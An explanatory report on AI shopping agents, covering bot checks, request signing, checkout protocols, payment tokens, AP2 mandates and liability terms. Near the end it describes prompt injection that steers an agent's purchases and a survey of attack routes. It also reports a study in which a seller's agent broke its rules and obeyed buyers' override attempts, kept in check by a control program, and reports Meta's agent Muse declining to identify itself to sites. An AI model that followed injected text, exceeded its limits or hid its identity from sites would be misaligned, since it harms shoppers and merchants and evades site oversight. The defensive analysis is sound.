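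Since 24 November 2026, Muse has sent shopping lists through Walmart's Agent Gateway, an approved channel described in Search Engine Journal's *Your AI Shopping Assistant Chooses From What The Store Hands It*. This should let it avoid the CAPTCHAs on Walmart's ordinary pages.

Other failures are harder to explain. Infobae also relayed reports that agents from Meta, OpenAI, xAI and a company called Instinct had stopped working on some sites, including Cars.com and Amtrak. Some Muse users said Google had blocked their accounts for "suspicious activity".

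Bot checks also catch people who aren't using agents. According to Engadget, Google says its CAPTCHA service may challenge people who use a VPN, which sends many users' traffic through shared servers. In *Urgent*, a post on Shopify's developer forum, a merchant named Hannah complained that bot checks were stopping real customers. She had tried to reach her store five times in one evening, from an iPhone without a VPN, and got in once. One merchant's complaint doesn't show how common such errors are, but shops that tighten their defences to catch more agents will probably get more complaints like it.

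### How an agent signs its requests

A provider that wants shops to recognise its agent can have the agent sign its requests. The usual method is Web Bot Auth, which Thibault Meunier of Cloudflare and Sandor Major of Google are drafting for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body that sets many of the internet's technical standards. A working group there adopted their draft on 1 September 2026, so the details may still change. As Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, set it out, a signed request for a page of running shoes works like this:

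1. The provider creates a pair of linked keys. It keeps the private key secret and uses it to make signatures. Anyone can use the public key to check a signature, but not to make one.
2. The provider publishes the public key in a key directory, a file at a standard address on its own website.
3. When the agent requests the shoe page, it signs parts of the request with the private key. These parts must include the shop's domain or the page's full address, as well as the address of the key directory. The signature also carries the time it was made, the time it expires and a code that identifies the key.
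4. The shop, or its bot-protection service, fetches the public key from the directory or uses a saved copy. It then checks that the signature matches the request and hasn't expired.
5. The shop decides what to do with the request.

An impostor can copy an agent's name into a request, but can't make a new signature without the private key. An impostor who obtained a signed request could still resend it until the signature expired, which is why Meunier and Major recommend that signatures expire within 24 hours. The copied signature would work for any page on the site if the agent signed only the shop's domain, but for only one page if it signed the full address.

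The draft also doesn't require an agent to sign the body of a request, where a shop's order form would normally put the size and quantity. For the signature to cover the order, a provider has to add a digest, a short code calculated from the body, and sign that too.

An agent's signature doesn't oblige the shop to do anything. Akamai, another large bot-protection company, describes checking the signature and applying the site's policy as separate steps in *Redefine Trust with Web Bot Authentication*. Its customers can allow, delay, challenge or block an agent whose signature is valid.

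### What a signature proves

A valid signature proves that whoever holds the private key for a published directory signed the request. If the directory is on Google's website, the shop can reasonably conclude that one of Google's agents sent it. That is enough for a shop to give an agent its own limits or remember how it behaved last time.

The signature doesn't prove that the shopper consented to anything. Meunier and Major state that it doesn't authenticate users or show that a request is authorised. If the agent misreads its instructions and orders the wrong shoes, it still signs the request. If a thief used a genuine agent to log in to someone else's account, the agent would send validly signed requests too.

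A signed identity doesn't prove good conduct either. A provider whose agent has a bad reputation can abandon its directory and start again under another address, and Meunier and Major don't try to prevent this. Their method is for honest providers that want sites to recognise them. Adding more signed information to a request wouldn't prove good conduct. Chowdhury (2026) proposes in *terms.txt* that agents sign a statement of their purpose, but accepts that the signature would show only who made the statement, not that it was true.

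The provider may also not be the party directing the agent. Thousands of customers can run their own agents on one company's platform, and a shop that trusts the company may not trust all of its customers. In the Cloudflare announcement *Your site, your rules*, Lee and Becker proposed sending an extra label with the request to name the agent's operator.

### Signing is voluntary

Bot-protection services have adopted Web Bot Auth faster than agent providers have. Arkose Labs' *Our response to the OpenAI-led open letter on cyber defense* reported that Arkose, Akamai, Cloudflare and Amazon's web firewall already check signatures on live traffic. One of the draft's two authors is a Google engineer, but Google signed only some of its Google-Agent requests when it began testing the method. It advised sites to keep relying mainly on older checks, such as network addresses, according to Search Engine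 Journal's *Google Testing Web Bot Auth To Verify AI Agent Requests*. Wang listed Atlas, Browser Use, Skyvern and Comet as agents that didn't take part. Perplexity's refusal to identify Comet has become part of its legal dispute with Amazon.

A shop can't assume that an unsigned request comes from an agent, because people's browsers don't sign requests either. It can let in the signed agents it trusts, but it still has to use fingerprints and behaviour to tell unsigned agents from people, and it will make some mistakes. If half of the 200 agents in the earlier example signed their requests, the detector would have 100 left to find and would still wrongly flag 98 people.

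Providers have a reason not to sign their agents' requests. When Arkose Labs asked Meta's agent Muse why it doesn't identify itself, one of its answers was that sites would block it if it did. An AI's explanation of itself is weak evidence of Meta's policy, but the worry is reasonable, because a signature that lets a shop admit an agent safely also lets a shop that wants no agents refuse it without risk of turning away a person.

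### Cloudflare's settings for agents

Cloudflare's default settings refuse many agents that identify themselves. Cloudflare sorts automated visitors into categories and gives all customers, including those on the free plan, separate settings for three of them. "Search" covers programs that build an index to answer later questions. "Training" covers programs that collect material for AI models. "Agent" covers software that acts for a person, usually in real time, including browser agents and programs that fetch a page when someone asks a chatbot a question. Site owners can allow each category, block it everywhere, or block it only on pages with advertisements, according to Cloudflare's *Block AI Bots*.

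Since 15 September 2026, Cloudflare's default for new domains has blocked both training bots and agents on pages with ads. Lee and Becker explained that this is because an ad suggests the owner wants a person to see the page. That makes sense for a news site, which earns nothing when an agent reads an article. It makes less sense for a shop that shows a few ads but earns most of its money from sales. If such a shop shows ads on its product pages but not at checkout, the default would block agents from the product pages while still letting them reach checkout.

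Existing free accounts were also due to switch to the default unless their owners opted out before the deadline, according to Engadget's *Cloudflare will filter out web crawlers that serve AI companies*. A shop on the free plan may therefore have started blocking agents in September without its owner changing anything. More than 20% of the web uses Cloudflare, and Chowdhury objects that one company's default now sets the initial terms for a large share of new sites.

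Cloudflare also has a "Transact" category for software that completes a checkout for a user, but it isn't one of the three categories that every customer can set. So a shop on the free plan has no simple setting that lets in agents that buy while blocking those that only browse. The two are also hard to separate in practice, because a browser agent has to view a product before it can order it.

Cloudflare also changed what "Verified" status means for a bot. A bot is verified when its operator has shown that it represents itself honestly and doesn't abuse its access. Cloudflare used to allow verified bots by default. Since July 2026, verification has only made a bot eligible for access, and the site owner's setting for the bot's category decides whether it gets in. Cloudflare still blocks unverified bots by default, but it has to detect them first.

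Lee and Becker want a web where honesty "earns you more access, not less". But an agent provider deciding whether to sign its requests has to consider that Cloudflare, by default, blocks verified agents on pages with ads, while an agent that looks enough like a customer may get through.

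## Checkout channels built for agents

An approved channel gives an agent provider a better reason to identify its agent than Cloudflare's defaults do. According to Shopify's *Carts and checkout for agents*, agents that identify themselves can use more tools and send more requests. An anonymous agent can still fill a cart, but it needs an access token or a signed request to create a checkout from its own server.

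Two open standards set out how checkout channels for agents work. Google, Shopify and other companies back the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP). Stripe, OpenAI and Meta created the Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP). Stripe's *Agentic Commerce Protocol* introduces ACP to developers. Under both standards, the merchant sets the price, controls the stock and remains the seller.

### A checkout under UCP

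Suppose the shoe shop supports UCP, and the agent is again looking for size 9 road-running shoes for under $120. Under UCP's *Checkout Capability*, the part of the standard that covers checkout, the purchase goes like this:

1. The agent reads a profile that the merchant publishes at a standard address on its site. The profile lists the functions the merchant offers and the payment methods it accepts.
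2. The agent creates a checkout by sending the product's code and the quantity. It can add the shopper's contact details, country and language, and a note about what the shopper wants.
3. The merchant returns the product's name and price, the total, links to its terms, and a status showing what is still missing. It should also include a link to its own checkout page.
4. The agent sends whatever is missing, such as an address or a choice of delivery, and the merchant recalculates the total.
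5. The shopper reviews the order and confirms it. The agent's app sends the payment details, and the merchant creates the order.

The checkout expires after six hours unless the merchant sets another time. Once the merchant has accepted the order, neither side can change that checkout, and the merchant must send the shopper a confirmation email.

The agent's app has to show every line of the merchant's total, in the sequence the merchant provides, and can't substitute its own sum. It may check the arithmetic, but if the lines don't add up to the total, the agent must not complete the purchase by itself.

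That check wouldn't catch the problem with the running shoes, because $112 plus $10 for delivery does come to $122. Only the agent can compare the total with the shopper's $120 limit. UCP has a field where the agent can describe what the shopper wants, such as "looking for a gift under $50", but the merchant uses it for recommendations and doesn't have to stay under the stated price. An agent that includes a budget there also tells the merchant how much the shopper is willing to pay.

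The merchant remains the merchant of record, the business that makes the sale, charges the card and is responsible for refunds. Google assures merchants that this is also true for the UCP checkout button it offers in Gemini and in AI Mode, its conversational search.

### Refusing an order or handing it back

When something prevents a sale, the merchant's reply includes an error with one of four severity levels, which determine what the agent's app should do.

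| Problem | Example | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can fix it | The phone number is in the wrong format | The agent corrects it and tries again |
| The merchant needs something its agent interface can't collect | The shopper has to pick a delivery window | The shopper continues on the merchant's own page |
| The merchant wants the shopper to review the order | The order is above $500 | The shopper continues on the merchant's own page |
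| There is no checkout to work on | Every item is sold out | The agent starts again or sends the shopper to the shop |

The $500 threshold is only an example, and each merchant can choose its own. A merchant could also send customers to its own page for their first purchase, or for any product that people often return. eBay's ban on orders "without human review" did not specify what counts as a review or where it should happen. A merchant using UCP can ask for a review of a particular order and have the customer complete it on the merchant's own checkout page.

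The merchant can also attach a warning, such as an allergy notice on a jar of nut butter, that the agent's app must display beside the product. The app can't hide the warning or let it disappear by itself. If it can't show the warning properly, it must send the shopper to the merchant's page.

UCP also restricts how the shopper gives final approval. The agent can choose a product and fill in the address, but it must then hand over to a "trusted and deterministic" screen, meaning an ordinary program that displays the order without a language model deciding what to show. Merchants and apps are exempt if they support mandates from the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which are signed records of what a shopper has authorised. AP2 describes mandates as strong cryptographic evidence that the shopper consented to the purchase.

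### ACP and the end of Instant Checkout

ACP divides a checkout into the same five operations as UCP: create, read, update, complete and cancel. The Agentic Commerce Protocol's *Getting started for Sellers* makes the seller responsible for calculating all discounts, taxes and delivery charges, and for taking the payment through its own processor. The seller also decides when a checkout is ready for payment. It declares in advance which payment methods it accepts and, when the agent sends payment data, checks that the method is one of them. If either side cancels, the seller releases any stock it had reserved.

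The guide tells sellers to use messages to explain the next step to the agent. UCP does more to return control to the shopper by requiring merchants to supply a link to their own checkout when they need the shopper's input.

ACP appeared in September 2025 alongside Instant Checkout, a feature that let people buy products inside ChatGPT. Etsy took part from the first day, and Shopify brands including Glossier and SKIMS followed. OpenAI retired the feature in March 2026, after only about a dozen Shopify merchants had gone live, according to the payments firm Eco. The digital agency Digital Applied (2026) also gives March 2026 in its guide to the standards.

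Few merchants connected their shops to ChatGPT's Instant Checkout before OpenAI gave up on the feature. Shopify has millions of merchants, so a ChatGPT user who wanted something from one of them would almost always have had to buy it another way. Even when agents have permission to buy, merchants still have to connect their shops.

The protocol continued after OpenAI's earlier checkout feature ended. PayPal joined as a payment provider in October 2025, and Eco lists a stable version from April 2026. OpenAI returned to checkout in November 2026 with ChatGPT Wallet.

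### Shopify's browser tools

UCP and ACP were designed mainly for agents that exchange messages with a merchant's server. Shopify has also built a channel for browser agents. It uses WebMCP, a proposed web standard that lets a page offer functions for an agent to call directly. Without WebMCP, a browser agent has to read the page and simulate clicks, which is slow and causes errors.

Shopify added WebMCP tools for searching and filling a cart in August 2026 and extended them to checkout in September, according to Shopify's *Changelog* (2026). Three tools do most of the work at checkout:

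- **get_checkout** reads the current state of the order, or the receipt once the order has gone through.
- **update_checkout** changes the contact details, delivery option, discount codes and payment method.
- **complete_checkout** places the order after the shopper confirms it.

The tools act on the checkout open in the shopper's browser tab, so the shopper can watch the details change. An agent can't use update_checkout to swap the shoes for another pair, because the tool ignores changes to the items. The agent has to go back to the shop to do that. At the cart stage, if the shopper has changed the cart since the agent last read it, Shopify rejects the agent's update and returns the current contents.

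Shopify doesn't provide checkout tools for business-to-business orders, draft orders or checkouts that include another shop's goods. The shopper has to complete those on the page. The tools work only in Chromium-based browsers, such as Chrome.

### Who checks that the shopper agreed

The Paypers also reported, when the checkout tools launched, that the shopper has to confirm an order first. Neither Shopify's *Web MCP tools* nor its overview of carts and checkouts explains how the shop would know that the shopper had confirmed. As with eBay's rule, the merchant has to rely on the agent provider's report of a confirmation given in the agent's own app. Shopify tells developers to sign their browser agents' requests with Web Bot Auth, but those signatures don't show that the shopper consented either.

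Only some purchases require a separate check, such as having the shopper log in to Shop Pay, Shopify's payment service, or answer a security challenge about the payment. These checks give the merchant better evidence than the agent's statement alone.

Shopify offers agents several other ways to reach a checkout, and the shopper's part differs between them.

| Route | Who places the order | What the shopper does first |
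|---|---|---|
| Browser tools | The agent | Confirms the order |
| Server tools, general access | The shopper | Reviews and pays on the merchant's page |
| Server tools, with Shopify's permission | The agent | Reviews a summary and confirms the order |
| Shop MCP, signed in to a Shop account | The agent | Confirms the total and chooses a payment method |
| Shop MCP, not signed in | The shopper | Reviews and pays on the merchant's page |

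In October 2026, Shopify launched Shop MCP, a service for adding shopping to any agent. MCP stands for Model Context Protocol, a standard that lets AI models use outside tools.

A merchant has the strongest evidence that the shopper approved a purchase when the shopper pays on the merchant's own page. Even there, a browser agent could press the button for the shopper. Shopify asks agents not to bypass its tools by operating the page's controls, but agents can ignore this request, as they can a line in robots.txt. With AP2 mandates, a merchant could check a signed record of what the shopper authorised.

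### Permission to complete a sale

Shopify's *Agentic commerce for every developer* (June 2026) announced that anyone could build "end-to-end agentic commerce" on its platform. Developers soon found that this didn't include placing orders from their own servers. In *How can a Token-tier UCP client obtain permission to call complete_checkout?*, Peter_Amadon asked Shopify's developer forum how his gifting app, Gratos, could get that access. The app could create checkouts that looked ready, but Shopify refused to complete them.

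Another developer, Manil Uppal, posted about a test on a live shop. The order came to $20.54, and its status changed to "ready_for_complete" once it had an address. When Uppal's agent tried to place the order, Shopify returned an error and a link to the merchant's checkout, and nobody was charged.

A Shopify employee explained that "ready" meant only that the order's details were complete. To place the order, an agent also needs Shopify's permission, and the merchant must enable that agent's sales channel. Shopify grants permission case by case and has no public application form or waiting list. A merchant can't enable an agent that Shopify hasn't approved for this kind of checkout.

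So a small shop on Shopify may be unable to let a new agent complete orders from its server, even if the shop wants to. Shopify has since opened an easier route through Shop MCP, which doesn't require an API key. According to Shopify's *Build shopping into your agent*, the agent can complete the purchase if the shopper signs in with Shop. A provider that wants to use only its own customer accounts must still get Shopify's permission or send shoppers to the merchant's page to pay.

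The restriction also doesn't stop every unapproved agent from buying. In the same discussion, a company called CartAI said it was already completing orders on Shopify with browser agents and would prefer to use UCP if Shopify let it. Some agents without access to the approved channel will keep using the ordinary web pages, where the merchant has less control over them.

### How much of the sale retailers release

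Large retailers can choose more freely which parts of a sale to open to agents. PYMNTS reported that QVC, the television and online shopping company, lets agents complete purchases. Tapestry, which owns Coach, sells through Google's AI tools but keeps agents off its own checkout. Billions Network found that agents could browse Coach's site but not buy, and Tapestry's policy makes it more likely that Coach intended this.

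Gemini hands Walmart shoppers over to the retailer's own agent, Sparky. Google can influence which running shoes a shopper sees, for example, but Walmart controls the basket, can suggest socks to go with them, and stays in contact with the shopper during payment. If a retailer let an outside agent run the whole purchase, it would still be the seller, but the customer might never see its site.

Adidas has moved to stop agents from making purchases, according to The Paypers. Retailers can benefit from AI-assisted shopping without handing checkout over to agents. PYMNTS estimated that about 61 million American consumers begin their shopping research with AI, and found that 59.7% of the most recent AI-assisted purchases were completed on Amazon's own website. Amazon can apparently refuse outside agents and still make many of these sales. A less familiar shop has more to lose by refusing them,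 since shoppers are less likely to visit it on their own after an agent fails to buy there.

### Checks before a discount, order or refund takes effect

A merchant that accepts orders from agents still has to check the agents' claims. Under UCP, an agent can claim that the shopper is entitled to a benefit such as a loyalty discount. The merchant may show the lower price during the session, but it must verify the claim before completing the sale. If the shopper claimed a store-card discount and then pays with another card, the merchant returns an error, and the agent can switch cards or give up the discount. UCP also requires merchants to handle checkouts with fixed rules, so a language model can't decide whether to accept an order.

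Merchants increasingly use their own AI agents, which can also make costly promises. A sales agent might offer too large a discount, or a support agent might agree to a refund the shop doesn't allow. In *Organizational Control Layer*, Shi, Mo and colleagues (2026) tested a program that checks each action a seller's agent proposes before it takes effect. The program can approve, change or block the action, or pass it to a higher authority.

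In simulated negotiations, a seller's agent faced 50 difficult buyers invented by a language model. Some buyers claimed to be poor to try to get a price below the seller's minimum. Others tried to obtain the seller's bank details or told the agent to ignore its instructions and issue a refund. The seller opened at $180 and could go no lower than $90, while the buyer could pay up to $120. If the agent offered $85, the control program raised the offer to $90 and let the negotiation continue.

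With OpenAI's GPT-5.4 as the seller and no controls, 94% of negotiations ended in a deal, but only 12% ended in a deal that broke no rules. The agent took at least one forbidden action in 88% of negotiations, and 205 in total. With the control program, 96% of negotiations ended in a deal that broke no rules, and no forbidden action took effect.

Shi and colleagues then compared six set-ups in a separate run to find out which part of the program mattered.

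| Controls on the seller's agent | Negotiations with a violation | Valid deals |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94% | 6% |
| Rules written into its instructions | 98% | 2% |
| Minimum price only | 42% | 50% |
| Blocking any action that breaks a rule | 0% | 62% |
| Control program without the ability to repair offers | 0% | 60% |
| Full control program | 0% | 94% |

Written instructions didn't help, but they probably didn't do any harm, since the difference between 94% and 98% is only two negotiations out of 50. Blocking prevented every violation but lost about a third of the sales that the full program saved, because a blocked agent often failed to make an acceptable offer of its own.

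The absence of violations is limited evidence that the program works, because it follows partly from the design. A program that raises every low offer to $90 can't let an $85 offer through. Attempts to trick the agent are harder to catch because the program has to detect them, and Shi and colleagues didn't report separate results for these attempts. If the program missed an attack in 5% of negotiations, there would still be about an 8% chance of seeing no misses in 50 negotiations.

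A fixed minimum could also help a buyer who noticed that the seller always came back with $90, because the buyer could keep making low offers until the price reached it. Shi and colleagues didn't test buyers who adapt this way. They found that when the gap between the seller's minimum and the buyer's maximum was small, the agent did slightly better without the controls.

The facts may also change between the decision and the sale. The shoes might sell out after the merchant's system has approved the order, or the price might rise from $112 to $118. *A Decision-Centered Reference Architecture for Trustworthy Agentic Commerce* (Sfiris, 2026) proposes that merchants keep a record of the facts behind each decision and compare them with current ones immediately before acting. The record includes codes calculated from those facts and from the result, so the merchant's systems can detect a change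 to either. If the price or the stock has changed, the merchant has to decide again.

The design also checks stock and the shopper's spending limit separately. If the shoes have sold out, the system should refuse the order for that reason and never contact the payment provider. If they are in stock but the total exceeds what the shopper authorised, it should refuse because of the spending limit. A support worker or the agent can then see which problem to fix.

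Sfiris built a small version in JavaScript and ran it through eight scenarios. In seven, the system allowed an action, and then a fact changed, such as the price, the stock, the spending limit or the returns policy. The system stopped the earlier decision from taking effect every time. The eighth scenario used data built to change after the system had checked it, and the system blocked that too. Sfiris then ran five experiments with one safeguard switched off in each, and the expected failure appeared every time. The software passed all 66 of its tests.

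These results show that the software does what its designer intended. Sfiris wrote both the rules and the scenarios, used only artificial data, and doesn't claim that the system is ready for a real shop. The paper's main practical lesson is that neither UCP nor ACP makes these decisions for the merchant, so an agent can send a correctly formatted order for shoes that the merchant should no longer sell at that price.

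### Merchants who did not ask for agents

Shopify automatically switched on its first browser tools for every store that used its standard theme system, with "nothing to install or configure", according to its *WebMCP support for Liquid and Hydrogen storefronts*. Stores built with Hydrogen, Shopify's toolkit for custom storefronts, can switch the tools off with a setting. Search Engine Journal pointed out that commerce platforms, infrastructure companies and agent providers may shape what agents can do on a site, along with the site's owner. Many merchants will welcome the extra customers, but some may not know that their shop now has tools for agents.

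Amazon's Buy for Me caused a bigger dispute because it included merchants who had no agreement with Amazon. The feature shows other brands' products in Amazon's app, and when a shopper orders one, Amazon's agent buys it from the brand's own website. In January 2026, owners of small online shops complained that Amazon had listed their products without asking. Some found out only when they received orders from unfamiliar Amazon email addresses. Others said the listings included products they had sold out of or never stocked.

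Amazon replied that it was testing the programme to help customers discover brands its store didn't carry and to bring those businesses more sales. It said any business could opt out by email, and that it would then promptly remove the products.

A merchant can't ask Amazon to remove a listing it doesn't know about, and a small shop may not notice one until an order goes wrong. Amazon's complaint about Muse showed that it expects more notice from agents that visit its own store. The small shops could have refused Amazon's agent through their terms or bot protection, but they would first have had to recognise it. In an approved channel, the merchant's system would have received a request before the sale and could have reported that the product was out of stock.

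## Payment limits, and who pays for a mistaken purchase

A shopper who types a card number into a chat with a shopping agent gives the agent, and anyone who misuses it, access to the card's whole credit limit. Payment firms offer safer substitutes, such as a card number that works only once. These limit how much the shopper can lose, but most of them can't show whether the agent chose the right product. If the agent chose the wrong one, the shopper usually has to return it or bear the cost.

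### Paying without handing over the card

Muse pays through Link, Stripe's digital wallet. The shopper connects the agent to Link once. To buy a pair of shoes, the agent sends Link a "spend request" for the amount, which the shopper approves with a passkey, fingerprint or face scan, according to Link. At more than a million businesses that accept Link, Muse can then use a payment method the shopper has saved in the wallet. For other shops, Stripe issues a virtual card that works once, for the approved purchase. Muse never receives the shopper's real card details. Stripe's *Giving agents the ability to pay* describes a similar arrangement for people who use personal agents such as OpenClaw.

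The shopper approves an amount here, not a product. Link tells customers it doesn't have access to their order details, so it can't check whether a $110 payment is for size 9 or size 10.

Card networks have their own controls on agent payments. Mastercard issues Agentic Tokens, which tie an agent to one cardholder and let it pay without the cardholder's constant involvement. American Express plans to issue tokens only to agents it has verified and to let cardholders manage spending controls in its app (*The next generation of commerce*, 2026).

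Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol uses signed web requests to show a merchant that an agent is genuine, according to *Protocol Deep Dive*, a comparison of agent payment standards. It doesn't carry a record of what the shopper agreed to buy.

### What a $120 token stops

Suppose a shopper wants size 9 shoes and gives the agent a token that allows one charge of up to $120 at one shoe shop within 24 hours.

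| What the agent tries to buy | What happens |
|---|---|
| A $150 pair | The charge fails because it is over the limit |
| A $112 pair with $10 delivery | The charge fails because the total is $122 |
| A $95 pair from another shop | The charge fails because the token doesn't work there |
| A $110 pair two days later | The charge fails because the token has expired |
| A $110 pair in size 9 | The charge goes through |
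| A $110 pair in size 10 | The charge goes through |

The last two charges look identical to the payment firm because the shop, amount and time are the same. The shop knows which size the agent ordered, but not which size the shopper asked for. Better fraud detection wouldn't help, because neither company knows both sizes.

The token limits the shopper's loss to $120, even if the agent misreads every instruction or someone takes control of it. Such a limit protects well against theft and runaway spending but poorly against ordinary mistakes, because a mistaken purchase tends to cost about as much as the right one would have.

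### What the shopper signs under AP2

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is meant to connect the payment to the product. Google announced it in September 2025 and has since donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops standards for secure logins. AP2 uses two mandates. The checkout mandate, which goes to the merchant, covers what the agent may buy. The payment mandate, which goes to the payment firms, covers how much the agent may pay, to whom and by what method.

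If the shopper is there to approve the order, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* works like this:

1. The agent fills a cart. The merchant works out the total and signs the checkout, to show that it will fulfil that order.
2. The agent prepares both mandates and sends them to a "trusted surface", which, like UCP's approval screen, can't rely on a language model.
3. The shopper reviews the order there and confirms it, for example with a fingerprint. The trusted surface then signs both mandates. Each contains a digest of the merchant's checkout, which ties it to that order.
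4. The agent sends the payment mandate to the credential provider, the company that supplies the shopper's payment details. That company checks the mandate and issues a token.
5. The agent sends the token and the checkout mandate to the merchant. The merchant checks that they match the current order and asks its payment processor to take the money.
6. The processor checks that the token belongs to this checkout. The processor and the merchant each return a signed receipt.

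AP2's designers accept that an ordinary checkout page can often do the same job as the mandates when the shopper is present. The mandates matter more when the shopper is away.

Suppose the shopper asks the agent to buy the shoes overnight if the price falls below $120. The agent first has to restate the task as it understands it. The shopper then signs "open" mandates, which contain the agent's public key and conditions instead of a finished order. When the agent finds a suitable pair, it signs "closed" mandates for that order with its own private key. The merchant and the payment firms receive both sets of mandates and check that the order meets the shopper's conditions. A thief who copied the open mandates couldn't use them without the agent's private key.

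| Condition | For the running shoes | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed merchants | One named shop | The merchant |
| Acceptable items and quantity | One pair from a list of product codes | The merchant |
| Allowed payees | The same shop | The credential provider and card network |
| Amount | Up to $120 | The credential provider and card network |
| Payment dates | The next 24 hours | The credential provider and card network |
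| Repeat purchases and total budget | Not needed for one pair | The credential provider and card network |

The last row is for regular purchases. If an agent may make *n* purchases of up to *c* dollars each, with a total budget of *B*, the most it can spend is the smaller of *n* × *c* and *B*. An agent allowed to buy shoes once a month for a year, at up to $120 a time, could spend up to $1,440. With a budget of $1,000, it could make eight purchases at $120, but a ninth at that price would fail.

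### Putting the size in the mandate

Unlike the $120 token, an AP2 mandate can stop an order for the wrong size. The sample mandate in *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* authorises one pair of women's size 9 shoes, with the size in the product code. If size 10 has a different code, the merchant has to reject an order for it.

This works only if the agent, which compiles the list, puts the right codes on it. In the sample, the acceptable item's title is "SuperShoe Limited Edition Gold", which doesn't include a size. A shopper whose screen showed only titles could sign for the wrong size without noticing.

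An exact list also removes some of the benefit of using an agent. A shopper who would accept any good road-running shoe under $120 needs the agent to list every acceptable pair before they leave. The agent then can't buy a better pair that comes into stock overnight. If the merchant isn't sure that an order fits the request, it can ask the shopper to return and approve it. Developers can also define new conditions, such as a general rule about size, but the merchant's system would need to support them.

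AP2 recommends that an open mandate expire as soon as the task allows, and the sample mandate lasts one hour. But an agent waiting for a lower price may need a mandate that lasts weeks, and anyone who takes control of the agent during that time can use the mandate too.

Developers who misread the documentation can get even a simple limit wrong. AP2 defines the amount range in cents, so $120 is written as 12000, but its short example gives a maximum of 100.50, which isn't a whole number of cents. Software that treated 12000 as dollars would let the agent spend a hundred times the shopper's limit.

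The payment firms can check the amount without seeing what is in the cart. This protects the shopper's privacy, but it means the merchant is the only company that can check an item's size. AP2 also doesn't cover every agent purchase. In a UCP checkout, mandates apply only if the merchant and the agent's app both support them.

### When someone misleads the agent

An agent reads product pages, reviews and messages written by strangers. Some of that text may contain instructions aimed at the agent, an attack researchers call prompt injection. If the agent follows them, the payment can be technically valid even though the attacker chose what to buy.

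In *SoK*, a review of research on the security of agents that trade and pay, Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined how such failures spread. They collected 142 papers, protocol documents and reports, and divided an agent system into layers, including the model's reasoning, its tools, its control of money and the settlement of payments. They then checked each pair of layers for ways a failure in the first could cause harm in the second while bypassing the second's defences, and identified 12 such attack routes.

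Banks check for stolen cards and strange charges, but they have no defences against failures in the model's reasoning. In the shoe purchase, if hidden text leads the agent to choose a poor $119 pair, the card is still genuine, the shop is allowed and the amount is under the limit.

Mao and colleagues group the threats into five areas. Two, agent integrity and transaction authorisation, apply directly to a shopper's purchase. The other three are trust between agents, market manipulation and regulatory compliance. Their proposed defences include making agents harder to mislead, controlling payments separately, checking where an agent's tools come from and verifying agents' identities. A shopper has reason not to rely solely on making agents harder to mislead, since Shi and colleagues found that a seller's agent broke written rules.

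The 12 routes are more useful as a checklist than as a measure of how often attacks happen. Mao and colleagues mark some routes as more speculative because few works in their collection support them directly. They also tested whether two people would classify 30 examples the same way. Agreement was high, at 0.87, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce, but that figure covers only the 17 examples that both people had fully labelled. The paper mainly covers agents that pay through blockchains and software interfaces without asking for approval each time, and it largely leaves out ordinary card purchases.

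AP2's designers assume that current technology can't prevent prompt injection, and they treat every agent as a possible attacker. The digests stop an attacker from moving an authorised payment to a different order. The credential provider releases a token only after checking the payment mandate, so an agent can't get a token just by asking. AP2 relies on the shopper's conditions to limit the harm if an attacker manipulates the agent's choice of product. It would therefore allow the purchase of the poor $119 pair if the pair's code was on the list.

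AP2 has a weaker defence against an agent that uses one open mandate several times. The agent must not sign a second order until it has a receipt showing that the first one failed, and its language model must not be able to alter those receipts. Credential providers, networks and processors may reject overlapping orders, but AP2 doesn't require them to. If a shopper allows three shops so that the agent can find the best price, an agent that breaks the rule could spend $120 at each, or $360 in total, unless the payment firms reject the extra orders. The shopper can prevent this by naming only one shop, or a payment firm can do so by issuing a single-use token.

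### The shopper receives size 10

If the agent bought the $110 pair in size 10 by mistake, without any attack, the shopper can probably return it. Link reminds customers that the merchant's return window, restocking fees and return postage still apply, so the mistake may cost a few dollars. For a final-sale item or a concert ticket, it may cost the full price.

Mastercard gives the example of an agent that orders unwanted blue briefs, and asks whether the retailer, the agent's developer or the shopper should pay for the return. It is working on an answer with partners, including AI companies. Some companies have already written answers into their own terms.

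The 22 March 2026 version of Target's *Terms & Conditions* allows shoppers to use only agents that both they and Target have approved. Target treats anything such an agent does within its approved permissions as authorised by the shopper. If a shopper allowed the agent to buy shoes, those permissions almost certainly cover a pair in the wrong size.

The terms are less clear if the shopper capped spending at $120 and the agent spent $150. One sentence makes the shopper responsible only for actions within the agent's permissions, which suggests the shopper isn't responsible for the $150 order. Another treats purchases by an authorised agent as the shopper's without mentioning permissions. Target would decide a dispute by looking at the permissions in force at the time, other evidence of authorisation, account protections and the law. Shoppers also have to review their agents' activity and report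 problems promptly.

Massar, in *Agentic Protocol Fragility*, argues that Target wrote these terms to fill a gap in protocols such as AP2, which specify the technology but few commercial terms. A retailer that writes the terms itself will naturally protect itself first.

Best Buy's rules, which ConductAtlas recorded in September 2026, make shoppers responsible for how their agents behave on its site. Shoppers must ensure that an agent identifies itself, doesn't imitate a person and doesn't get around CAPTCHAs. These duties cover access to the site, not who pays for a wrong order. They are hard for shoppers to meet because, for example, only Meta can decide whether its Muse agent identifies itself.

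### Stripe's refunds and American Express's promise

Stripe's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2026) go further than Target's. A shopper who connects an agent to Link authorises the agent's transactions "whether those transactions were intended by you or not". That includes purchases caused by bugs, made-up information or misread instructions, and purchases that differ from what the shopper asked for. The only exception is a technical failure or error on Stripe's side.

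Link may still refund a purchase if the payment itself went wrong. Its refund rules cover duplicate charges, unauthorised or fraudulent charges, charges after the shopper disconnected the agent, and charges without the shopper's biometric approval. The shopper must first try to resolve the problem with the merchant, and must ask Link within 120 days. Link refunds up to $500 per transaction and decides each case individually. If the complaint is that the agent chose a different product, merchant or option from the one the shopper intended, Link won't consider it and tells the shopper to contact the agent's provider.

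Link also has separate protections for some purchases in the United States. According to Link's *What are purchase protections?*, these can cover return fees, which would help with the size 10 shoes. The Paypers reported that the protection lasts 90 days and applies to eligible purchases from selected merchants. It isn't clear whether an agent's purchases qualify, but Link emails the shopper when a purchase does. Stripe sometimes pays the shop with a separate payment method and charges the shopper afterwards, in which case the shopper loses the original card's offers, benefits and rewards.

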